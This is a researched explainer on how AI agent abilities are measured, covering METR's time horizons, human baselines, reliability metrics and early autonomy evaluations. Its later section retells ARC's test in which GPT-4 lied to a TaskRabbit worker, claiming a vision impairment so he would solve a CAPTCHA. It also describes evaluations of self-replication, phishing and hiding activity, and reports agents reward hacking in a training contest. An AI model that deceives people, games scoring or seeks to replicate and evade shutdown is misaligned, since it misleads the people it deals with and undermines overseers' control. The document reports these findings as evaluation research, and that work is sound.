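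Kwa and colleagues reject that reading because they think the pay scheme made the human figure artificially low. It probably did, since someone who quit to earn more elsewhere might have been able to finish the task. But the result does clarify that when METR calls something a four-hour task, it means the task took four hours for the people who finished it, and other competent people may have failed. An agent that passes half of such tasks is therefore not necessarily less reliable than the people in the comparison.

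### Tasks that nobody timed

METR had no successful human baseline for 21 of the 169 tasks that Kwa and colleagues counted, so it estimated their length using test runs under looser conditions and the times for similar tasks.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* describes how weak such an estimate can be. No baseliner completed the task its author had written, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the author had recruited. Both the author and the tester earned more if the reported hours were higher. The author vouches for the tester's honesty but not for the payment arrangement. METR's data lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

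Repeating METR's analysis without the estimated tasks hardly changed the trend, possibly because agents failed most of those tasks anyway, so it made little difference whether METR called them 10-hour or 18-hour tasks. The estimates would matter more if agents began passing them. Kwa reports a colleague's point that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a consistent error in their lengths could distort the measured speedup in progress in 2025. METR's measurements now depend on these longer tasks, since the best agents it tests pass most of the short ones.

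### Newcomers and people who know the project

METR also timed people on real work, comparing its maintainers with outside baseliners on five recent problems in its own software. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a baseliner 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a baseliner spent 113 minutes on a version that still needed changes before it was usable.

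Baseliners often had to learn about the project's tools and statistical methods before they could start. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 didn't have to learn the tools, but they had trouble with the wider context of the code. One task was to add simple comments to ten files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes and a baseliner more than an hour and a half, and the models failed in all of about 30 attempts. Overall, the models' success rates were roughly what METR would have predicted from the baseliners' times, and lower than it would have predicted from the maintainers' times. These models are long obsolete, but the difference between baseliners' and maintainers' times doesn't depend on them.

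METR advises people to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Its tasks are self-contained, which reduces the disadvantage of being new to the work but does not remove it. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took a quarter to three-quarters of the time.

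Whether agents should be compared with newcomers or experienced staff depends on the risk being assessed. Someone breaking into an unfamiliar company's network is a newcomer, so a newcomer's time is a reasonable standard for hacking. But an agent that replaces a developer's research staff has to match people who have worked on the same code for years. METR's task lengths are based on newcomers' times, so they make agents look closer to that level than they are.

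### Witkin's critique

Witkin considers the baselines too poor to support any conclusion about how fast agents are improving. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional contacts and got about three successful attempts per task, and the same person often attempted several tasks. He argues that nobody can generalise from such a group to software engineers, let alone to "humans". He also objects to hourly pay, because slow baseliners are paid for more hours and only the fastest person on each task earns the speed bonus. As evidence that the times are too long, he cites METR's own comparison with its maintainers.

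The criticism of the sample is correct, and METR concedes part of it. Kwa writes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners. He says the numbers are small because writing tasks and timing people were both very expensive. In a reply to the HCAST contributor, one of the study's authors said the baselines cost more than $150,000.

The pay scheme probably did less harm than Witkin suggests. A baseliner paid $80 an hour for a task that takes three hours on average would get a $120 bonus for success, which is half of $80 × 3. Taking four hours instead of three would raise their total pay from $360 to $440 but lower their hourly pay from $120 to $110. They would therefore earn more by working slowly only if they had no other task waiting. METR saw people rush or quit, though others may have taken their time.

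METR usually responds that the trend matters more than the level. If every recorded time is ten times too long, so is every horizon, but horizons still double at the same rate. Witkin answers that the errors may not be uniform, because specialists might finish the long tasks in a fraction of the recorded time and save little on the short ones. If agents progress from 10-minute tasks to 10-hour tasks, their horizon appears to grow by a factor of 60, or about six doublings. But if the 10-hour tasks really take a specialist one hour, the true factor is 6, or between two and three doublings, and progress has been less than half as fast as it looked.

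The objection is sound in principle, but there is little evidence for it. METR has times from both maintainers and baseliners for only four jobs, and each took the baseliner between 69 and 113 minutes, which is too narrow a range to tell whether the gap grows with length. Two of the known biases push the other way, because reading the instructions inflates the times for the shortest tasks most, and dropping failed attempts lowers the times for the longest. Estimated lengths that are too high would support Witkin, but nobody knows the net effect of all these errors.

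Witkin is also right that the error bands around METR's trend line leave out uncertainty about the human times. Kwa and colleagues tested this separately by multiplying each task's length by a random factor, based on how much baseliners' times varied, and the forecast changed little. Random errors largely cancel out across tasks, however, unlike an error that affects all the long tasks in the same way. Kwa replies that the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even such an error would not change the doubling time much.

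Replying to readers in Transformer, which published the critique, Witkin said that the graph shouldn't change anyone's mind at all, beyond persuading them that AI is getting better at software engineering. That goes too far, because horizons have grown from seconds to hours since 2019, and errors of the size found in METR's own data, up to about 18-fold, can't account for growth of a thousandfold or more. But they could easily account for the difference between an agent with a two-hour horizon and one with a ten-hour horizon. Policies that depend on whether an agent has reached a certain level need that difference measured well, so Witkin's critique is more damaging for them than for forecasts of the trend.

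### What the same money buys

These time measurements leave out the agent's cost, although a longer horizon could simply reflect heavier spending. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if costs grow faster than horizons, the best agents are becoming less competitive with people even as they complete longer tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimates that costs have not outpaced horizons. By its figures, leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that share has not risen.

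A note on metrics from METR (2026) recommends taking spending into account whenever an agent's score keeps rising with it, as happened on AISI's hacking tasks. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed doing this with a measure called the expenditure horizon. Evaluators plot how much improvement agents and people each achieve at different budgets. Agents usually find the easy improvements quickly and then slow down, while people keep going. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two lines cross. Agents achieve more than people for the same money below that budget, and less above it.

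METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, across 82 records. According to an earlier METR note (2026), such contests are appealing because the work resembles real AI research and the long list of human entries gives some idea of how much effort each improvement took. The Muon optimiser, a training method that contestants invented for the speedrun, is now widely used.

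To estimate what the human effort cost, METR interviewed two contestants about six of their records. Together, the six records made training 9.8% faster and took about 142 hours, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the effort behind every contribution since January 2025. Its estimates averaged 10 hours for each 1%, but they were too low where METR could compare them with the contestants' accounts. Correcting for that gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400 for each 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500.

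The true figure could be much higher. METR left out about 500 hours that one of the two contestants said he spent on background thinking and discussion over the year. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two reported spending directly on a record.

METR first ran agents from a record set in 2024, but found that the models already knew about later improvements. It started again from record 78, set in March 2026, and checked that no model knew what came after it. Six models each worked alone for up to five days, with 32 graphics processors and a budget of up to $10,000 for tokens and experiments. Because training times vary by chance, METR re-ran the claimed improvements more than 40 times.

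The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in these checks, so their expenditure horizon is $0. The other four models scored between $600 and $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and about 1.5% faster, respectively. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have made it 4% faster.

According to METR, running the agent twice wouldn't double the gain, because an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement and soon runs out of them. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' ideas good enough to adopt, but those ideas accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, but called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the rejected ideas were fitted so closely to the contest's finishing line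 that METR regards them as a form of reward hacking.

The result depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work, as METR's own check shows.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Expenditure horizon, Claude Opus 4.8 | Expenditure horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If a 1% speed-up costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8 was still ahead of them when its budget ran out. If it costs them $1,000, the agent is worth using only up to a spending limit of little more than an hour's wages. METR argues that a yardstick is still useful for comparing models, and the two leading models stay close together in every row. As a measure of how far agents are from human researchers, the figure is only as reliable as the two contestants' recollections and the model's guesses it is based on.

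The study also doesn't measure people working with agents, which is how most researchers would use them, and some of the human improvements before record 78 were already made with help from AI. METR expects the measure to stop working eventually, because the lines no longer cross once an agent gives more improvement than people at every budget. METR notes that if this became true across AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

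### What evaluators should report

A reader can judge a human baseline only if the evaluators publish how they obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio) (2025)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, has a section on this that would suit agent tests equally well. It asks developers to report:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the evaluators recruited them
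- the statistics on their performance, with a reason if the summary measure differs from the one for the model
- any differences between the human test and the model's
- the conditions of the human test, including the resources that people could use

A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and give another point of reference, such as expert judgement. METR's published account of its time horizons covers most of the list, which is why Witkin could criticise the recruitment and pay in detail.

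Developers' own reports have been less complete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations? (2025)* compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole STREAM standard, which includes human baselines. All three reports gave several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently, and a few were missing from every report.

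## How do passes and failures become a claim about human level?

Once people and agents have attempted the same tasks, evaluators know how long each task took a person and how often the agent passed it. The invoicing repair took a person 25 minutes, and the agent passed in seven runs out of ten. METR combines more than 200 such pairs of results into a single figure, the time horizon. A claim that an agent "can do four-hour tasks" usually refers to that figure, and its meaning depends on the curve METR fits and the success rate it reports.

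### What counts as a pass

Each run must first be scored as a success or failure. Many tasks have only right and wrong answers. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of a study by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), sets pass marks that represent human performance. On most of these tasks, the pass mark is the target score that the baseliners had to reach. On the eight-hour research tasks, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

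Human performance enters the calculation twice, in the pass mark and in the length of the task. An agent that gets most of the way to the pass mark scores the same as one that achieves nothing. This matters most on the research tasks, where agents in early 2025 often made some progress but stayed below the human score.

### Fitting the curve

Agents pass short tasks more often than long ones. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% to nearly 0%:

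p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a person time t, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and p is one half. The logarithms are to base 2, so their difference measures the gap between t and h in doublings. For example, a 16-hour task is two doublings longer than a 4-hour task.

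If an agent has a horizon of 240 minutes and a β of 0.6, the difference between the logarithms for a 16-hour (960-minute) task is −2, so the exponent is −0.6 × −2 = 1.2. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.32, the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + 3.32), or about 23%.

The same calculation in reverse gives the 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 240 minutes halved 2.31 times, or about 48 minutes.

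| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

METR finds h and β for each model by searching for the pair that makes its actual passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family, meaning a group of similar tasks such as crosswords of different sizes. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the family's size, so 16 related tasks together count as much as four unrelated ones. (METR's own formula uses natural logarithms, which makes its β larger for the same curve. The 0.6 in this example would be about 0.87.)

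### Half a day or half an hour

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on its original suite of 170 tasks, and the 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Both figures describe the same agent on the same runs, so the length of task it can be said to complete depends on the success rate required.

The two figures differ by a factor of almost 11, so β is about 0.4 and the curve is flatter than the one in the example. When the curve is this flat, the agent fails some short tasks and passes some very long ones, so task length is a poor predictor of success.

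The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is usually smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first study, had horizons of 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates human times from models' results instead of timing people, puts the best models of its time at about 2 hours for 50% success and 40 minutes for 80%.

The 50% and 80% time horizons grew at almost the same rate in Kwa and colleagues' data, doubling every 212 and 213 days respectively. A fourfold gap between them equals two doublings, so tasks that agents could do half the time would be within reach at 80% about 14 months later, as Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*

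### What a horizon does not mean

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up.

METR's tasks cover only a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do half of everything that takes a person four hours.

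A set of short tasks also doesn't count as one long task. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. What METR means by a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

A tenfold increase in the horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models with methods from exam design, which estimate how hard each task is from which models pass it. METR's curve assumes that every doubling in human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then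 climbs again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They don't dispute the exponential trend, and their version predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

### How precise the number is

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, dates from January 2026 and has 228 tasks, ranging from about a second to 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. The estimate for a strong model depends largely on these few long tasks.

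METR calculates a margin of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, then of tasks within them, then of runs, and refitting the curve each time. For Opus 4.5, the original suite gave a 95% interval from under 2 hours to about 21 hours. The larger suite narrowed it to roughly 3 to 12 hours.

The interval widened again for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 hours or 20.

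Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. If an agent passes nearly everything, including the 30-hour tasks, its results fit a horizon of either 40 or 400 hours, because the suite has no 100-hour task on which the two predictions would differ. The results rule out a short horizon, but they provide only a lower bound. Since May 2026, METR's results page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would also have to find a programmer who was free for a month.

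The choice of statistical method also matters more near the top of the suite. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which used regularisation, a standard technique that penalises extreme values to avoid fitting noise. The penalty applied to β and made every curve too flat. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had also generally pushed 80% horizons down, so METR's pre-correction figure of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 is probably somewhat too low.

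A flat curve also explains an odd result from the same METR note. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at longer tasks. Removing those failures also almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours.

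METR tried several other reasonable changes to the analysis. It left out the roughly 15% of tasks whose text and solutions are public. It also tried to correct for errors in the human times, since it estimates that only 80% of single baseliners' times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. To do this, it added more random error to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error.

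| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| All tasks, after the March correction | 12 hours |
| All runs on tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Public tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Public tasks left out, and adjusted for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Every figure lies inside the published interval, but every change lowers the estimate. The drop from removing public tasks comes almost entirely from a few research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. METR also warns against relying on the adjusted figures because the extrapolation is very uncertain.

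Other curve shapes lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR compared the shapes by repeatedly hiding one family of tasks and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted the results best. This suggests that differences in steepness between models, including the unusually flat curve for Opus 4.5, may be mostly noise.

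### At least once, or every time

Suppose two agents pass half their runs on two-hour tasks. One always passes the same half of the tasks and fails the rest. The other has an even chance of passing any task on each run. They have the same average, but a user could learn which tasks to give the first agent and couldn't rely on the second for any of them.

Evaluators run each task several times to distinguish agents that pass it occasionally from agents that pass it reliably. If an agent passes a task with probability p and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, called pass@k. Its chance of succeeding in all k tries is pᵏ, called pass^k. Evaluators calculate both for each task and then average over tasks.

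GPT-5 fell between the two imaginary agents. It always passed about a third of the tasks that take roughly two hours and always failed another third. If it has a 50% chance of passing each remaining task, then in eight tries it would pass at least once on 1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5⁸) of the tasks, or 66.5%, and all eight times on 1/3 + 1/3 × 0.5⁸, or 33.5%.

| Number of tries | GPT-5, at least once | GPT-5, every time | Even chance on every task, at least once | Even chance on every task, every time |
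|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 42% | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 65% | 35% | 94% | 6% |
| 8 | 66.5% | 33.5% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

METR's data as a whole looks more like the GPT-5 columns. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the task length at which an agent has an even chance of passing four runs in a row. That length was on average about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. On the example curve above, it would be nearly 7 times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard for the agent.

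An agent's failures depend mostly on which task it gets and less on luck. An agent with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes will do most half-hour jobs nearly every time and a few of them almost never, rather than having an 80% chance on each one.

### Ord's half-life model

A logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but does not explain why. Ord proposed a simple explanation in 2025. If the agent has the same small risk of making a ruinous mistake for each minute a task would take a human, its chance of success halves every time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. That amount is the 50% horizon, which is the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay.

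This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Each further "nine" of reliability makes the horizon ten times shorter. At a doubling time of seven months, agents would need about two years to gain each nine, or about 14 months at the 131-day doubling time that METR has measured for models released since 2023.

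Ord overlaid his curve on METR's charts and judged that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, better for some models and worse for others, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. His curve predicts a ratio of 0.32 between the 80% and 50% horizons, which is close to the 0.25 measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but much further from the 0.09 for Opus 4.5.

The model fitted people less well. The baseliners succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour and a half. If their risk of failure were constant, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the figures mix people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

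In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption that an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. Hamilton (2026) had fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the risk to stay constant or fall, and Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that Hamilton found a falling risk for every model. The curve's shape parameter, which would be 1 if the risk were constant, was around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

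Which curve is right matters little near the 50% horizon and a great deal far from it. Here are all three for an agent with a four-hour horizon:

| | Half-life model | Logistic curve, β = 0.6 | Weibull curve, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 77 minutes | 48 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 6% | 23% | 20% |

In Hamilton's fits, the logistic curve matched the data only slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

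Zhao argues that Ord should not have inferred a falling risk from these curves. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. At 8 hours, it passes almost none of the first kind and 71% of the second, for an average of 36%. At 16 hours, the average is 25%. If every task had the same constant risk, the average would have fallen from 36% to 13%. The agent's risk of failure therefore appears to fall as it works, although it never changes within any task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

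Repeated runs of the same task can help here too. In METR's data, Zhao found no sign that the risk falls, which is a good reason to doubt that it does. For the five strongest models in the older dataset, the results even suggested that it rises, but the evidence for this is weak. The results rest on assumptions that the data can't verify, and for the newer dataset the effect disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The study is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which Zhao checked.

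More direct evidence comes from tests that interrupt long jobs. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give the example of an agent that completes each of four repairs 80% of the time. At that rate, it should complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something about the long job is making the individual repairs harder.

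Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a software benchmark in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Almost half of the later failures were on bugs that the same agents could fix from the correct version. So, at least in software, an agent's earlier work can make its later work harder, and the half-life model does not account for this.

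### Measuring reliability directly

A horizon doesn't measure whether an agent can handle a reworded instruction or tell when it has failed. Researchers began to test consistency separately in 2024 with τ-bench (tau-bench), in which an agent plays a customer-service worker, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds. Its creators reported pass^k because a company needs the same request to succeed for every customer. Other researchers later found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the scoring key.

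Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used the 26 sound airline tasks together with GAIA, the set of assistant tasks described earlier. They borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering, where regulators do not accept a good average as proof of safety, and divided reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs give the same outcome by similar steps and at similar cost
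- robustness, or whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instruction
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this causes

They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran every task five times. They also had a model write five paraphrases of each instruction, and they made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

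Accuracy rose a lot over the two years between the oldest and newest models, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when only the wording of the instruction changed. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt the same task.

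Newer agents may still be much more useful, because Rabanser and colleagues designed the scores to be independent of ability. To measure how consistent an agent's outcomes are, they take its success rate p on each task and calculate (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five runs scores a perfect 1 because its outcome never changes, while one that passes four out of five scores 0.36. An agent that improves from never succeeding to usually succeeding therefore becomes less reliable by this measure, even though it is more useful.

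The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. The separate results, such as the sensitivity to wording, are better evidence, because someone giving an agent a job can't know which of several equivalent phrasings will work.

### Is 50% too low a bar?

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, and some commentators worried that the model had "broken" the graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that this was true only at an arbitrary 50% success rate. He argued that the tasks would still be hard enough if METR required 80% or 95% success. He considers reliability the main problem with generative AI, and says that a graph based on only 50% success does not address it "at all".

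After the March correction, Opus 4.6 had a published 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. The 80% horizon, or a much shorter one, is a better guide for someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon for practical reasons. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would pass 30 such tasks in a row about three times in four, and would then look the same as a perfect agent. Faulty tasks would be an even bigger problem. Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test, contain errors, so a model could not score 99% by answering correctly. When METR updated its suite, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed 53, generally because of confusing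 instructions, scoring errors or opportunities for reward hacking.

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects 99% horizons to follow the same trend. That is a reasonable guess, but it extends a pattern seen at two success rates to a third, where the candidate curves differ most.

People are not perfectly reliable either. METR's March note mentions research in which people failed at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time, so a 99% horizon for people might include little beyond trivial tasks. METR's baseliners also failed many of their attempts, so comparing an agent's 99% horizon with the times of successful baseliners would hold the agent to a standard the baseliners did not meet.

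The success rate an agent needs depends on what happens after a failure. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it works alone. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may need a success rate far below 50%. For judging whether a model could replace a research staff, 50% is too low unless a person or program can easily tell good results from bad ones.

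## Why did the first agent tests find models far below people?

Evaluators need many tasks of known length, and an agent that passes some of them, to calculate a time horizon. The first tests of general autonomy, in 2023, had about a dozen tasks, and agents failed most of them. The evaluators wanted to know whether a model could replicate without human help.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then assessed whether this program, starting on a cloud server with a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

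The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces of the agent's activity, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) concludes that the model was ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The report gives no scores for individual tasks and no completion times for people, so its conclusion is a judgement about what the model couldn't do rather than a measured comparison with people.

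OpenAI called the results preliminary. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the tasks) and had no access to the version OpenAI released. That version had a longer context window and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge these abilities reliably.

In one test, GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, and lied to him about being a robot. People did much of the work, according to the full record in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, but most people who heard of the test heard only about the hiring and the lie.

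In the prompt, ARC told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted an account with a paid service that solves them, and that its task was to hire a human to open the account. ARC also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a fake name and a debit card with $250 on it. ARC had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher typed and clicked as the model instructed, described each page to it in text, and was forgiving when an instruction was unclear.

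The agent wrote the job advertisement, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account. Logging in required another CAPTCHA, and the agent proposed giving it to a copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. The researcher replaced this step with one pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The agent then sent the worker a screenshot. After a second CAPTCHA appeared, the worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then told him it had a vision impairment.

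The worker solved the CAPTCHA, but before using his answer, the agent gave him five stars, a good review and a 10% tip. By the time it returned to the login page, the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the run. OpenAI's summary stops when the worker provides the answer.

The model seems to have invented the lie itself. Nothing in the published part of the prompt told it to deceive the worker, although the fake name gave it a role to play. The episode is therefore reasonable evidence that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie when a task called for one. But the agent didn't come up with the plan to hire someone, recover from its own mistake or get into the account. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the story, also stresses how much the researchers supplied.

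ARC Evals let people step in when the agent got stuck on something trivial, because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of the models of the time. That is a sensible way to anticipate future abilities, but it cannot show what an agent does alone. In its next study, the team intervened only to get past refusals.

### Twelve tasks

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents from versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them twelve tasks. The easier tasks included finding a password stored on a computer. The harder ones included setting up an open-source language model, building a new agent from scratch, and obtaining a chosen person's login details through phishing.

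The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones. Kinniment and colleagues still expected that fine-tuning the same models could produce substantially better agents, even if the training was unrelated to replication. They also warned that their results gave little assurance about the next generation of models, such as one trained with 100 times the effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. They wanted developers to run further tests on such a model during training.

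Google reached a similar result that December. Its report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), describes tests of the same kind and says that the agents were not close to succeeding on most of them.

### How much help would the agent have needed?

If every agent fails nearly every task, the results can't show which agent came closest. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore added two measures to their tests of "self-proliferation", their term for acquiring resources and replicating.

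Evaluators split each challenge into milestones, substeps that they could test separately. An agent that cannot install a language model on a rented server may still manage to log in to the server or download the model.

The other measure is how much help an expert would have to give for the agent to finish. This help is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. An expert who picks the best of eight proposed actions supplies three bits, because 2³ = 8. An expert who writes out a long command that the agent would never have proposed supplies many more.

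Google's report on its open model *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the results for three models on ten challenges.

| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges passed from start to finish | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Challenges with every milestone passed | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Milestones passed | 16 of 45 | 22 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Expert help needed for all ten challenges | 13,026 bits | 12,462 bits | 11,046 bits |

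The models scored the same on the first measure. Gemma 2 could not complete even the easiest challenge, installing a Bitcoin wallet. Measured by milestones, Gemini 1.5 Pro could do more than half of the substeps, including every substep of two challenges that it never finished in a single run. Agents could do many of the steps individually well before they could do them in sequence without a ruinous mistake.

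Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% more milestones than Gemini 1.0 Ultra but still needed 85% as much expert help. It required about 1,100 bits of help per challenge, equivalent to an expert choosing the best of eight actions nearly 370 times. The newer model had probably first learned the steps that required less help, so counting milestones made it look closer to success than it was.

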